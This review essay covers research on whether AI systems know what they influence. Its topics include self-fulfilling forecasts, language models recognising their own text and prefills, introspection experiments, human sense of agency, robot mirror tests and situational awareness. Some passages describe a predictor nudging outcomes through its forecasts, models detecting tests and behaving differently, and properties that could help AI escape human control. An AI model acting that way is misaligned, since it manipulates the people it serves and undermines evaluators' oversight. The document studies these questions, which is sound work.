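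The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the listed actions cover every way the forecasts could affect the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants. If the options don't specify what to order, a forecaster could nudge the professor towards a cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal.

### Separating the forecast from the choice

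*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to let a predictor keep its knowledge of its influence without training ever rewarding it for using that influence. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed dataset to match the probabilities the data support. It could answer questions about what would happen if someone released a particular forecast, but developers may not reward it for the consequences of its forecasts. They also may not choose between versions of it by comparing the versions' errors after release, which rules out the kind of selection that caused failures in the unit tests. The results of its forecasts can enter the data for a later training run as ordinary records.

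A separate program decides what to release. It looks for a fixed point, which is a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking its release into account. If there are several, the program chooses between them by explicit criteria. In the bank example with three accurate forecasts, it could publish 0.1 because bank runs are harmful. Somebody still has to choose which outcome to bring about, but people can inspect the criteria behind the choice.

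The paper specifies requirements and doesn't test a working system. Its main safety theorem bounds the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor, but the bound is useful only if training doesn't make dangerous predictors much more common than they would be by chance. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think it doesn't, and acknowledge that one of their central requirements is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

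The design also divides the components of agency from the ship example between two programs. The predictor has an action-effect model of releasing forecasts, but it needn't identify those forecasts as its own. The other program uses that model to decide what to release. Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't one.

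## Do language models recognise their own output as their own?

Bengio and colleagues' predictor never has to recognise its own forecasts, but a chatbot's input includes every word it has written. If the chatbot could tell its own words from other people's, it would have one component of a self-model of influence, the part that identifies which entity in its model of the world is itself.

### Simulators and closed loops

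Pretraining gives a model no reason to work out the effects of its outputs. G. and Lindsey connect this with the *simulator* view of language models, which the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed. On this view, a language model can play any character in its training text, such as a pirate or a physicist, but has no identity of its own. Because of post-training, it usually plays a helpful assistant, but it has no special connection with that character either.

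The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued in 2023 that this state was unstable, first in the post *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* and then in the paper *Predictive Minds*, written with von Stengel and Leventov. Both draw on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that organisms reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense by revising their predictions and by acting on the world. Language models already act in this sense, since people publish the models' text and carry out their plans. But a model hardly ever learns from the results, because developers train a new generation only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that models would become more self-aware as they learned from these results more often, for example if developers trained them on their own conversations with users.

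They give the example of someone who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. That person could try to find themselves on the screens by looking for their hair colour, but waving a hand is a very effective method.

In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan raises two objections. The first is that you could find yourself without moving, by looking for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agrees that such clues exist but thinks they are slower and less reliable. He adds that many language models from companies other than OpenAI call themselves ChatGPT, which is a reasonable guess for a model that has only read about language models. Filan's second objection is that a model reads each token it has just written, so the loop is already closed. Kulveit partly accepts this but replies that the loop closes only within a conversation, while most of what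 a model knows about causes comes from pretraining, where there is no loop.

### Entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey looked for signs of self-recognition in how confidently models predict the next token. They measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens.

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and it is 0 when the model is certain. When Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own chat answers, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, as if it gave one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3%. On ordinary web pages the median was 1.74 nats, about the same as choosing between five or six equally likely tokens. Overall, G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on text that a model wrote itself (*on-policy* text) than on other text.

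Much of the gap between chat answers and web pages could come from the greater variety of web pages rather than from authorship. A fairer test used five post-trained models from different developers (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi). Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee, then read all five sets of answers, presented as if they were its own turns in a conversation.

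Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This rules out one model's prose being easier for all of them to predict, because they would then all have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pretrained version of Llama had about the same entropy on these texts regardless of who had written them.

The effect didn't depend entirely on the assistant character. When the researchers told all five models to speak as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. But Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default assistant, which suggests that post-training gives that character a special status.

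The advantage for a model's own text also grew with model size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters (weights) to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

### Where the effect appears in training

OLMo-3 is an open model with published versions from each stage of its training. G. and Lindsey tested the 32-billion-parameter version and compared its entropy on its own text with its average entropy on the other models' answers.

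| Latest stage of training | What the model learns from | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | existing text | about the same | about the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers | lower | higher |
| Direct preference optimisation | pairs of answers, one marked as better | lower | lower |
| Reinforcement learning | its own attempts, checked for correctness | lower, with a wider gap | lower, with a wider gap |

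The two middle stages, which were enough to produce the effect, trained the model on text from other sources. This fits poorly with the idea that models learn to recognise their own words by seeing what those words lead to. A weaker form of Kulveit's prediction still holds, since the gap did widen in the one stage where the model learned from its own attempts, but that stage only modestly strengthened an existing effect.

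G. and Lindsey find this surprising and don't have a full explanation. They suggest the cause may be how developers select the training answers, or that post-training usually trains the model to predict only the assistant's turns. This training could make the model more confident when it writes those turns. It would then write more predictable tokens, and reading them could make it even more confident.

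### Surprise

The last step of that explanation relies on *surprise*, which is −log p for a token to which the model gives probability p. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their surprises are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats, and the entropy of the prediction is 0.80 nats. If the model picks the next token at random with these probabilities, the average surprise will also be 0.80. The average will be higher for another writer who often uses the third token. So a model could react differently to its own text just by tracking surprise, without representing who wrote it.

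G. and Lindsey tested whether surprise affects confidence. They took a fixed piece of text, added a single token that the model had considered more or less likely, and measured the entropy of its next prediction. With H for the entropy before the token, H′ for the entropy after it and S for the token's surprise, the results roughly fitted

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

The sensitivity a was similar for Llama in a chat, Llama reading web pages and the pretrained version reading web pages. The constant β was close to zero on web pages and strongly negative in a chat. So in a chat, Llama became more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as it should have expected.

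They also found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to different levels of surprise. Pushing Llama's activity towards a high-surprise pattern raised the entropy of its output, and pushing towards a low-surprise pattern lowered it. Llama's internal representation of its own entropy was also easy to find, but changing it had almost no effect. In a chat, changing it over a range of 0.93 nats moved the entropy of the output by only 0.04 nats. These results are good evidence that surprise helps cause the change in confidence, but they don't show how.

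### Recognition or familiarity?

A model can find text unsurprising without having written it, as with a nursery rhyme it has memorised. In the example with three tokens, a stranger who always chose the first one would surprise the model less than the model's own random choices do. G. and Lindsey accept that likelihood and familiarity both contribute to the low entropy. They also cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models judging pieces of writing prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

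Their best evidence that Llama detects more than surprise comes from comparing its internal activity in two sets of conversations with the same format. Llama had written the assistant's turns in one set, and a Qwen model had written them in the other. The directions that represented surprise and entropy in one set were nearly unrelated to those in the other. Something in Llama therefore distinguishes the two kinds of text, beyond how surprising each token is. But the Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters, so Llama may have been responding to a difference in style or quality.

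I think the entropy result shows that a model is sensitive to its own text, which is weaker than recognising itself as the author. It doesn't show that the model discounts its own words as evidence, because the self-deluded predictor in the box game also became more confident after its own picks.

G. and Lindsey don't claim to know how models detect on-policy text. They suspect that models use a mixture of methods, including noticing the style and the assistant's character, and comparing the text with earlier intentions. They ran some of the experiments only on Llama, and all the models they tested were well behind the best available. They used simple prompts and didn't test agents that mix their own words with large amounts of text from tools and files.

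### Intentions and prefills

To study intentions, G. and Lindsey collected 50 answers to each of eight open-ended requests, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For all eight, the post-trained Llama picked the same topic far more consistently than the pretrained version. The researchers conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before writing its first token.

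They then gave Llama a *prefill*, which is text that someone else places at the start of a model's answer. The prefill was "Haggis is", and it followed either a request to describe haggis or the open request for a food. Llama's later predictions had higher entropy after the open request, as one would expect if it had been planning to write about something else. The pretrained version showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down what might follow.

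Llama could also report prefills when asked. The researchers told it that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its answer, and asked it to answer the question and then give a verdict. To find out what the verdict depended on, they edited Llama's stored record of the user's request. (A transformer keeps the results of processing each earlier token, so that it can refer back to them.) They made two kinds of change:

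- **Causing a false alarm.** Llama freely chose a food. The researchers then replaced its record of the open request with its record of "Describe haggis". In all eight topics, there was some point at which this change made Llama say that its own answer was prefilled.
- **Hiding a real prefill.** Llama received the open request and a prefill about haggis. In the five topics where it reliably noticed such prefills, its probability of reporting one was between 0.56 and 0.99. After the same replacement, this fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the other.

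The change worked even when the researchers waited until Llama had finished its answer and was about to assess it. By then, Llama had already processed the answer and any surprises in it. The researchers split the effect of the change into two parts. The part that involved the representations of surprise and entropy didn't alter the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. So Llama's verbal reports of being prefilled depend on a different mechanism from the one that links surprise with confidence.

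The edited record, which G. and Lindsey interpret as Llama's stored intention, is also a record of what the user asked for. If Llama's record indicates that the user asked about haggis, an answer about pizza will look wrong to any careful reader, even one who didn't write it. The experiment shows that Llama compares the answer with something it stored earlier, but not whether that was a plan or just the request.

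### Did you mean to say "bread"?

Lindsey's experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this problem better because it kept the request the same. He showed models from Anthropic's Claude family a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident.

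Lindsey then repeated this, but added a pattern of activity that represented bread while the model was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. In one case it invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind, then admitted that the explanation was odd. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the matching pattern after the prefill. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the added pattern hadn't just overwritten what it read.

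The result suggests that the model checks a word against what it was disposed to say earlier. But the added pattern might have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" looked like a natural reply. The model would then be judging whether the word fits, which it could do for anyone's reply.

In a better-known experiment in the same paper, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Noticing injected concepts was most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the network, while detecting prefills was most sensitive just past halfway. The two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms, so evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about the other.

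### Are these reports introspective?

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and this dependence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent the state *as* its own, rather than merely output its contents. He acknowledges having only indirect evidence for the last condition.

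One objection to do with the second condition, raised by Morris and Plunkett (2025) in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, is that an intervention can change a state and also produce an accurate report by a separate route. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Morris and Plunkett regard noticing an injected thought as the best existing test for ruling this out, because a pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of having been tampered with. The prefill experiment is less protected against this problem, because the model has to say whether it meant to say "bread" and the added pattern is also about bread.

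Other critics accept that something internal causes the reports but question what it is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models notice only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they left the model's activity alone and used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could both tell injections from normal trials, but they often described the obsessive prompt as an injection too. They still couldn't tell the prompt from an injection when given "the text was manipulated" as a third answer. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

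In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reach a similar view using a different method. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, which often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. When one of them, a Qwen model, named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Under some injections, it also answered yes to absurd questions. At one setting, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked if it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

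One of the experiments used a prefill to replace the model's "Ok" with an irrelevant word such as "Bread" before asking about injected thoughts. Neither model then claimed an injection unless there was one, so an odd word in its own turn wasn't enough to cause a false report.

Two papers partly answer these critics. *Latent Introspection* (2026) notes that prompts also change a model's internal activity. A model that mistakes a strange prompt for an injection may therefore have access to its own state and be wrong only about the cause. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where it locates the intervention, which supports a causal link between the state and the report. But Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could also link the two causally. A program that prints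 "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passes a threshold would often be right without representing that activity as its own.

### Training models to report their own states

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) avoids part of this dispute by asking models about states that a researcher can check. Proprioception is the sense of where your limbs are without looking. Some language models contain many small subnetworks called experts, and in each layer a router picks a few of them to process each token. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat", what the entropy of the model's prediction was at that word, or which next token was most likely other than the one that actually followed.

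Nothing in the conversation reveals the answers. In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess about the top expert would be right once in 256 tries. A model might still learn which expert usually handles "cat", so Geiping gave less weight to examples that a simple table of common answers would get right. Training also changes the model and therefore the correct answers, so he read each answer from the model's activity at that moment.

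The main test model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to answer most kinds of question, but not how much of the routing weight went to the top expert. When training had changed which answer was correct, the model mostly gave the new one. It failed to identify which of two experts ranked higher when they were nearly tied. The training hardly changed the model's other behaviour, except that the model claimed human attributes less often.

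Geiping shows that models can learn to report facts about their own processing that nobody could infer from the text. Knowing what it would have written at a given point could help a model spot a prefill. But this wouldn't establish who wrote the text, because Geiping's questions can also be about the user's message, and a model can correctly report what it predicted after a word there without having written the message.

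### Prefills in later models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models without looking inside them. They found trivial questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written everything itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, noticed 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned an untouched answer. With the most helpful prompting, it noticed 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

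Noticing an insertion and resisting it were nearly unrelated (correlation 0.08). When the inserted text was the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 said in 28% of cases that the text wasn't its own but went along with it anyway. In other cases it returned to its usual preference while claiming to have written the inserted text. The style of the text mostly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, and conflict with the model's preferences mostly affected whether it resisted. This resembles the split between confidence and verdicts in Llama, although Wang and colleagues have no evidence about the internal mechanisms.

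Results on realistic material were less consistent. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own work on software repairs and close to chance on ordinary chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the other way round. Some models were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the repair work it saw, including most of its own successful repairs. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue.

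When Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant's turn and asked the model to continue, models almost never mentioned the change, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Models can sometimes work out who wrote a passage when asked, mainly from clues that an outside reader with the same information could also use. People do this as well, for example when they recognise their handwriting on an old note they don't remember writing.

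Recognising a passage as one's own is also different from knowing what effect it had. Suppose an assistant drafts an email and later has to say whether it wrote the draft and whether anyone received it. Low entropy, a familiar style or a stored intention could help it answer the first question. The answer to the second depends on whether another program sent the email. An assistant that knew how that program worked could answer it even if it thought someone else had written the draft.

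## How can a system find out which part of the world it controls?

In Kulveit and colleagues' example of the security cameras, you can find yourself on the screens by waving, because you know when you waved and can look for a figure that waved at the same moments. According to one influential theory, the brain makes this kind of comparison whenever we move.

### Matching sensations with commands

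The *comparator model* began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. Researchers later used it to explain the *sense of agency*, which is the feeling of controlling events through one's actions. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, describe the model using someone who turns on a light:

1. The person wants the light on, and their brain works out a command that will make their hand press the switch.
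2. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it (the *efference copy*) goes to a system that predicts what the person will sense next.
3. The brain compares this prediction with what the senses report.
4. If the two match, the person feels that they turned on the light. If the light stays off or comes on in an unexpected colour, the feeling is weaker.

The brain may also use this prediction to weaken the sensation of your own touch. In *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006) tested whether a prediction causes this weakening. Ten participants tapped with their right index finger on a sensor just above their left one. Each tap triggered a motor that tapped the left finger with 2.7 newtons of force, so it felt like tapping one finger with the other through a solid object. A second tap of varying strength followed,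 and participants said which of the two was harder.

The self-made tap felt about as strong as an outside tap of 1.9 newtons. When the motor waited half a second before tapping, it felt like an outside tap of 2.6 newtons, so the weakening had nearly disappeared.

The brain apparently weakened the sensation because it predicted the contact, not because it noticed afterwards that both fingers had felt something at once. To test this, the researchers sometimes moved the sensor away without telling the participant. The right finger then met only air, but the motor still tapped the left finger at the usual moment. This tap felt like 2.0 newtons, almost as weak as when the fingers seemed to touch.

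Another ten participants made the same movement but never touched the sensor. An immediate tap felt no weaker to them than a delayed one, although it always came at the same point in the movement. So a regular link between movement and sensation wasn't enough to weaken the tap, and the brain seems to have needed to expect contact. But it can revise when it expects that contact. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, participants used a robot to stroke their own forearm. After getting used to a 150-millisecond delay, they were less likely to say that a delayed stroke was more ticklish than an immediate one.

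A system can cancel a predictable sensation without recognising it as its own doing. Bays and colleagues discuss electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric currents and also produce currents. If researchers block a fish's electric organ and deliver an artificial pulse whenever the fish sends the command to discharge, its brain learns to cancel the pulse. But it also learns to cancel a pulse that arrives whenever someone bends its tail. The brain predicts both pulses, but the fish caused only the first, and only in that its command triggered the equipment.

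### When the feeling of control is wrong

*The Senses of Agency and Ownership* describes the comparator model as well supported for movement but less certain as an explanation of the sense of agency. Schreiner and colleagues think the feeling comes from getting the outcome you wanted, whether or not that outcome matches a prediction based on the motor command. They asked participants to move a pen to aim an invisible cursor at a target, with their arms hidden under a cloak. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the researchers sometimes swapped the colours for shots near its edge.

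According to the comparator model, people should feel in control when the colour fits their movement, including when a bad shot turns the target red. Instead, participants rated their control higher when the target turned green, however good the shot had been. The comparator model could explain this if participants' brains hadn't detected the narrow misses and so had predicted green every time, but a second experiment that allowed larger misses led to the same conclusion.

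People can even feel in control of someone else's body. *The experience of agency* describes an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which another person's hands appeared where the participant's own would normally be. Participants heard an instruction before each movement and felt a high degree of agency over the movements, although their own arms stayed still. There was presumably no motor command to copy. Seeing the hands in the right place and hearing in advance what they would do was enough to produce the feeling.

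These results concern a feeling, but a system can track what it controls without having that feeling. They also show why it isn't enough to ask a person or a machine what it controls, since the answer may depend on how things look or what someone has told it.

### Finding yourself in a game

*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (De Freitas et al., 2023) tests self-identification through performance in simple video games. It defines the self as a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, together with the recognition that this body is the agent. To play well, players had to work out which of a set of candidates they were.

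This can take only a few actions. Suppose four identical dots move around a screen. You control one with the arrow keys, and each of the others moves in a random direction at every step. If you press left, your dot moves left, and each of the others has a one in four chance of doing the same. A single press rules out all three other dots with probability (3/4)³ ≈ 0.42, two presses with probability (15/16)³ ≈ 0.82, and three with probability (63/64)³ ≈ 0.95. If you press keys at random, a friend who can see the screen but not your keyboard can't tell which dot is yours.

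An action-effect model tells you that the left key moves something left, but you have to act to find out which dot is yours.

The 124 human players in the study were nearly optimal at identifying the character they controlled. Well-known algorithms that train neural networks by reinforcement learning were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complicated games. One plausible reason is that ordinary games usually give the player's character a fixed appearance, so an algorithm can learn what to do when that character is near a ladder without having to discover which object it controls.

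That was true of some standard algorithms in 2023. Many newer agents use pretrained models that have already learned a lot about games, bodies and mirrors, so they may identify what they control in a different way.

### Robots in front of a mirror

In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees could use a mirror to examine their own bodies. Researchers have since reported similar behaviour in dolphins, elephants and magpies, but they disagree about whether it requires self-awareness or only a learned match between movements and images. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) adapts the mirror test to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

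Each model controls a humanoid robot in a simulated room and sees through the robot's eyes, but can't see its body directly. The room contains an unlabelled mirror and three cubes of different colours. At each step the model can move forwards or backwards, turn by 30 degrees, or finish. To succeed, it must find out the colour of its body and finish next to the matching cube within 100 steps. A random choice of cube would be right a third of the time.

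The researchers ran each of eight models 21 times in this room and 21 times in each of four variations:

- **No mirror.** The model has no way of seeing its colour, so any success comes from guessing or some other cue.
- **False text.** The prompt begins by telling the model that it is a robot of a certain colour, which is wrong.
- **Other robots.** Between one and six other robots move around, some of them similar or identical in colour.
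- **Hidden reflection.** Clutter and other robots partly block the mirror. There is no cube to choose, and the model has to state its own colour when it finishes.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False text | Other robots | Hidden reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
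| Gemma 4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 5 | 33 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 10 | 33 | 38 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 |

With only 21 runs, most of these figures have a standard error of around 10 percentage points. Some scores are below a third partly because models explored until time ran out without choosing a cube, which is a sensible response to having no mirror.

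Removing the mirror shows how much a model's success depended on it. Qwen's score fell from 71% to 14%, so it was clearly using the mirror. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 43% to 38%, so its score with the mirror is hardly evidence that it used it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 11 of its 21 runs without a mirror. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so with eight models tested, this result could easily be luck.

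The false text in the prompt hurt Sonnet, the best-performing model, the most. Sonnet chose the right cube in only 14% of these runs, even though the mirror was in view in all of them. It had already shown that it could read the mirror, so it probably gave more weight to the prompt. A model might take "you are a red robot" as an instruction about its role, so the low score may not reflect a failure of self-recognition. But it does mean that a true statement in the prompt could have produced a high score by itself.

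The models' statements about themselves did not reliably show what they knew. Sonnet named a colour for its body in every run without a mirror, and when there was a mirror, it named a colour before seeing the mirror 62% of the time. In the false-text condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its correct colour at some point in 95% of runs but picked the matching cube in only 33%. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that a model's statements about itself don't show that it has identified itself from what it sees.

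The low scores with a hidden reflection are harder to interpret. The prompt for that condition included instructions to explore the room and observe the other robots, but none for the models to work out their own colour, although their replies had to include a field for identifying themselves. For most models, the usual failure was not committing to a colour, which may be due to the instructions as much as the clutter.

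The condition with other robots comes closest to the self-finding games. Ziliotto and colleagues intended it to require models to work out which reflection followed their own movements. But a model could also look for a robot that appeared in the mirror and nowhere else in the room, or for one facing straight towards it. The prompt also included an instruction to use "mirror evidence", so models didn't have to discover that they were looking at a reflection. A model that picked the wrong robot could still choose the right cube if that robot was the same colour as its own.

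### What knowing one's own action adds

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) studies a system simple enough to allow much tighter experimental control. A small neural network receives four noisy signals and predicts their next values. It also outputs an action, a single number that is doubled and added to one of the signals, so the network causes some of the changes in its own input.

Ye measures the value of knowing this by training two predictors. They both use the network's internal state, but only one also receives the action. *Agency gain* is the difference between their squared errors:

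Agency gain = error without the action − error with the action.

Suppose the action adds either 2 or −2 to a signal at random, and the rest of the signal has an unpredictable part with a variance of 1. The best predictor has an expected error of 4 + 1 = 5 without the action as an input, and 1 with it. The agency gain is therefore 4, an 80% reduction in error. In Ye's main set-up, the reduction averaged 84% over five runs.

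Unlike empowerment, agency gain depends on what the system actually does and on what the predictors have learned. If the action never changes, the uninformed predictor can learn the action's effect as a fixed part of the signal, and the gain is zero. This happened with two of Ye's training methods. One directly rewarded a larger agency gain, but the network settled on a nearly constant action and the gain vanished.

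A large gain doesn't show that the network represents itself as acting, because the predictor would improve just as much if it were given information about someone else's action with the same effect. Ye therefore runs three further tests, each of which removes something different.

In one group of networks, the action depended on the network's internal state. In a control group, Ye replaced the action with random noise, which the network could not influence. The noise matched the action in its average, its variability and how closely each value resembled the one before. When Ye removed the action or the noise from the world for 2,000 steps, the first group recovered to 74.8% of its previous accuracy and the control group to 57.2%. Both groups had lost a similar disturbance, so the difference suggests that the first had learned something about how its state affected the signal.

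However, the action also differed from the noise in that the predictor had access to the state that produced it, which made the action's effects easier to predict than the noise. The first group could have learned this regularity like any other, without marking the changes as its own.

**Removing the action from the predictor's input.** The informed predictor received a zero in place of the action, which still affected the signal. Its error rose to about 17 times its usual level, which shows that it relied on the action. This test can be misleading. In one failed method with a nearly constant action, the error rose to about 140 times its usual level because the predictor had adapted to receiving the same number every time, and replacing that number with zero made its predictions worse.

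**Removing the training signal.** Ye trained networks to encode whether they were currently acting. Accuracy reached 95.3% in the group that really acted and 91.9% in the control group. After Ye removed this training signal and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps, accuracy was still 94.9% in the first group but had fallen to 53.9%, close to chance, in the control group. Ye concludes that a network keeps a self-representation only if it helps with prediction. But the networks' weights were frozen during those steps, so further learning couldn't have preserved a representation for being useful. The result shows that the first group's representation was more durable, but doesn't explain why.

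Ye tested whether the network's internal state showed that it had acted within the last 50 steps. The test detected recent action only 12.3% of the time, even though Ye had trained the network to record it. Detection rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network a running average of the size of its recent actions as an extra input, which plays a role like that of the efference copy. This improvement isn't surprising, because the extra input contains most of the answer. But the low detection rate without it shows that a network can adjust for its own actions while keeping little record of having acted.

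These systems are very small. The network's state is 192 numbers, and the whole model has fewer than 100,000 parameters. Most results come from a single run, and attempts to extend the method to choosing movements on a two-dimensional grid failed. The results are therefore weak evidence about how large models work, but the idea of disconnecting the action could apply to a system of any size.

### Unplugging the joystick

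Arcade machines often play a demonstration when nobody has put in a coin. A small child may move the joystick, believing they are driving the car on the screen. The car looks right, and a parent may have said "you're the red one". The child will find out that they aren't driving only by noticing that the car doesn't turn when they steer.

The mirror task has no equivalent of this demonstration. Removing the mirror rules out guessing, and the false text shows whether a model relies on the prompt, but neither changes the link between the robot's movements and its reflection. A self-finding game in which all the candidates look the same can rule out recognition by appearance, but a player might still succeed by learning where its character usually starts or how it tends to move.

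A disconnected-action control deals with all of these because it keeps the picture and the prompt the same and removes only the link between the model's actions and what it sees. In the mirror task, researchers could replace the mirror with a window onto an identical room, where a robot of another colour moves independently. A model that recognises its reflection by appearance would conclude that its own colour was that robot's. A model that checks for control would turn left, see that the figure didn't follow, and conclude that it couldn't infer its own colour from the figure's.

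The figure has to keep moving naturally, which is why Ye's matched noise is important. If the figure froze, a model could detect the stillness without detecting that it had lost control. In one of Ye's failed variants, the network learned to detect stillness instead of its own influence.

The model also has to vary its movements. If it always walks forwards, it can't distinguish a figure it controls from one that always walks forwards anyway. If it chooses at random among four movements, a figure it doesn't control will match five in a row with probability (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

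But a short program could detect a disconnection by comparing each command with the figure's next movement and printing "not me" after three mismatches. It would pass this test without any model of what the movements could achieve.

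## Do language models know what their actions can change, and use it?

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can draft, save and send emails. If it knows that saving a draft leaves the client's inbox unchanged and that sending one can't be undone, it knows something about its own influence. But it might still send a half-finished draft, so researchers have to measure its knowledge and its behaviour separately to find out whether it uses what it knows.

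### Which parts of situational awareness concern influence?

Researchers often discuss this kind of knowledge under the heading of *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, include the ability to apply that knowledge. The term covers at least three subjects:

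- **Identity:** "I am a language model."
- **Setting:** "This conversation is a test."
- **Influence:** "This command will delete the only copy of the file."

Knowing one doesn't guarantee knowing the others, but they are connected. In a simulation, for example, a delete command removes nothing that anyone needs. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that its actions have no consequences there. Such a model would be right about its influence, and the test could overstate how much harm it would do elsewhere.

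*Position: The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of situational awareness. The last column of the table sorts them by subject.

| Level | What the system can do | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-recognition | Identify itself as an AI or a language model | identity |
| 2. Context recognition | Tell an evaluation from real use | setting |
| 3. Training awareness | Understand how its developers trained it and what they rewarded | identity |
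| 4. Strategic awareness | Reason about what its outputs mean for its own future existence, modification or deployment | influence |
| 5. Self-modelling | Predict its own behaviour and reason about its limitations | identity |

This proposal comes from a position paper rather than an experiment. Sahoo and colleagues argue that each level builds on the ones below it, but a system could know what it can influence without having the other kinds of knowledge. A coding agent could know which files a command will overwrite without knowing whether it is being tested. Level 4 is also narrow because it covers only effects that in turn affect the system itself. Knowing that an email will upset a client wouldn't count unless upsetting the client could lead to something like retraining.

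Sahoo and colleagues also argue that better general reasoning tends to increase situational awareness, since the same rules of logic apply to reasoning about chemistry and about oneself. But conclusions also depend on premises, so an assistant with a false description of its email tool will draw false conclusions about what it has sent, however well it reasons.

The 2023 workshop paper *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* directly tested whether language models could judge how they can and cannot influence the world. Only the most capable models of the time did better than chance, and telling a model that it was a language model raised its score by 9 to 21 percentage points.

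### Why reviewers disagree about the evidence

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that might help an AI system escape human control. Six of the studies concerned situational awareness, and the reviewers counted three as evidence for it and three as evidence against. They called the evidence conflicted and gave three reasons to doubt the positive results:

- **Memorised benchmarks.** A model may recognise a published test because the test was in its training data, not because it has worked out that someone is testing it.
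- **Learned phrasing.** A model that describes its own behaviour correctly may be repeating a kind of answer it has learned, without consulting any representation of itself.
- **Mixed measures.** The studies don't clearly separate well-judged confidence, memory, consistent behaviour and a real model of oneself.

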